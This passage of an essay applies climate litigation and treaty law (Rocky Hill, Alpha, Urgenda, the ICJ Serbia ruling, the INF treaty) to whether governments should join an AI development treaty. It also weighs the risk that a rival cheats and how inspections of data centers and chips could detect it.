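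The decision is also a weaker precedent than it first seems. Preston held that the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community were enough to refuse it, and that its emissions were a further reason. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, the barrister Josie Walker (2019) points out that the court was deciding a planning appeal on its merits, unlike many leading climate cases, where judges review whether a decision was lawful. The decision has still been influential. Environmental Law Australia reports that in September 2019 a state planning commission refused another large coal mine, at Bylong, for similar reasons.

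### Where judges accepted the argument

Other Australian judges have agreed with mining companies. In 2014 the Land Court of Queensland accepted that a very large proposed coal mine called Alpha would not raise global emissions, because power stations in Asia would burn just as much coal from other suppliers if it did not open. In 2016 the state's Court of Appeal held that the Land Court was entitled to take this into account. In 2022, on different evidence, the Land Court rejected the same argument for another mine in the same region.

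These cases look inconsistent, but the judges were answering different questions.

| Case | What the judges had to decide | Did it matter that the harm might have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia, 2007 | Did the state breach its duty to try to prevent genocide? | No |
| Serbia, 2007 | Does it owe compensation? | Yes, and Bosnia got none |
| Urgenda, 2019 | Must the state cut its own emissions? | No |
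| US coal leases, 2017 | Did the agency assess the effects of mining properly? | Yes, but the agency lacked evidence |
| Rocky Hill, 2019 | Should the mine go ahead, all things considered? | Possibly, but the company lacked evidence |
| Alpha, 2014–2016 | Should the mine go ahead, all things considered? | Yes, and the court accepted the evidence |

Someone weighing the consequences of a decision can reasonably ask what would happen otherwise. A state that has a specific duty to act, or not to act, usually can't excuse a breach by saying that the result would have been the same anyway. A government deciding whether to sign an AI treaty is in much the same position as the judges in the mining cases, and should consider the evidence that its rival would build the AI. Once it has signed, its position is closer to that of the Dutch government or Serbia.

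### How far the climate cases apply to AI

Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to global warming, wherever it comes from. The ICJ relied on this when it said that scientists can work out each state's total contribution. The risk from AI may not add up this way. In the earlier example, the risk is 12 percent whether one country builds or both do. It would be wrong to say there that no reduction is negligible, because a country that stops alone does not reduce the risk at all. The climate cases are a better guide to risks that do accumulate, such as the risk of accidents, which grows with each additional developer.

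The Dutch court's other reason still applies, because it doesn't depend on emissions adding up. If each of two countries can escape its duty by pointing to the other, neither has a duty, even though together they could remove the risk. The ICJ's reasoning about Srebrenica fits AI even better. A genocide is a single event that one state may fail to prevent, but the judges still expected each state to try, because several states together might succeed.

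The Dutch case also differs from AI in that the judges had a number to enforce. Climate scientists had found that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020, and governments had repeatedly endorsed this figure at climate conferences. The Dutch state did not dispute the danger. Even so, the judges wrote that courts should order a government to act only in clear-cut cases. Governments have not agreed on such a number for AI, and they disagree about how dangerous it is. A court asked today to order a government to slow AI development would probably refuse, whether or not it accepted the replaceability argument.

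### When the other side breaks a treaty

A state that keeps an AI treaty while its rival breaks it could end up much weaker, and treaty law allows for this. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend or end a two-country treaty if the other side commits a material breach, which is a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty with many members, a state can suspend its own obligations if such a breach radically changes the position of every member. Disarmament is the usual example, and a ban on superintelligence would probably qualify too. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts most of it as customary law.

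The United States used this remedy in 2019 against Russia, which it accused of testing and deploying a missile banned by a 1987 treaty on medium-range nuclear forces. Russia denied the accusation. The United States first made the accusation publicly in 2014, but it did not suspend its obligations until almost five years later, in February 2019. It left the treaty that August. An AI treaty would need a much faster procedure. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles the treaty prohibited. An AI treaty between only two countries would eventually face the same objection about countries outside it.

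Unlike the replaceability argument, suspension requires a breach. A government that expects its rival to cheat has to wait for evidence of a breach or use any right to withdraw that the treaty gives it. The ICJ's climate opinion confirms that a state that has breached an obligation must still perform it.

A government that broke the treaty first could plead necessity. The plea succeeds only if breaking the rule is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and does not seriously harm an essential interest of other countries. A state also can't use the plea if it helped create the danger. Hungary tried it after abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, and the International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997, partly because Hungary had contributed to the situation it complained about. A state that raced until the treaty took effect, and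 then broke it for fear of its rival's system, would have difficulty meeting almost all of these conditions.

### What a reciprocal treaty changes

"They will build anyway" is a forecast about a world without a treaty. If both countries agree to stop, the relevant probability is the chance that the rival builds in secret after promising not to, rather than q, the chance that it builds when the United States abstains alone. This could be much lower than q, because the rival would get American restraint in return for its own, would have to hide the project, and would lose that restraint if anyone found out. But it isn't necessarily low, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program showed.

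A treaty can still be useful even if the rival is likely to cheat. In the earlier invented figures, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if both countries build and 12 percent if only the rival does. Suppose both will build without a treaty, we will keep the treaty if there is one, and nobody will catch the rival if it cheats. The third column uses the figures for a more dangerous rival, which would create a 20 percent risk if it built alone.

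| Chance that the rival cheats | Risk with a treaty | Risk with a treaty, more dangerous rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 6% |
| 60% | 7.2% | 12% |
| 100% | 12% | 20% |

The treaty reduces the risk if the rival is equally dangerous, even when the rival is certain to cheat, because one program is still safer than two. If the rival is more dangerous, the treaty is better than no treaty unless the chance of cheating is above 75 percent. So a government that cares only about global risk should usually want the treaty. The serious objection is that the cheater might come to dominate the country that kept its promise (the disadvantage argument), and the answer to it is to catch cheating early.

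How early inspectors must detect cheating depends on the gap between the two countries. Suppose that China is seven months behind when both stop, and that the United States would need two months to restart its program. If China cheated at full speed, it would catch up in seven months, so inspectors would have to detect the project within five. If hiding the project halved its speed, they would have twelve months. China has no such margin, because a secret American restart would widen the gap from the first day. Chinese officials would therefore have reason to demand stricter inspections, or something else in return, such as access to chips.

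In 2026 outsiders could check some of this. They could spot large data centers by satellite and count most of the advanced chips, because few companies make them, though they would miss smuggled ones. To learn what a data center is doing, inspectors would need to visit it or rely on monitoring devices in the chips, and a treaty would have to provide for both. Any limit based on chips would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. A ban on the very largest training runs could probably be enforced reasonably well if both governments admitted inspectors. Neither has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centers.
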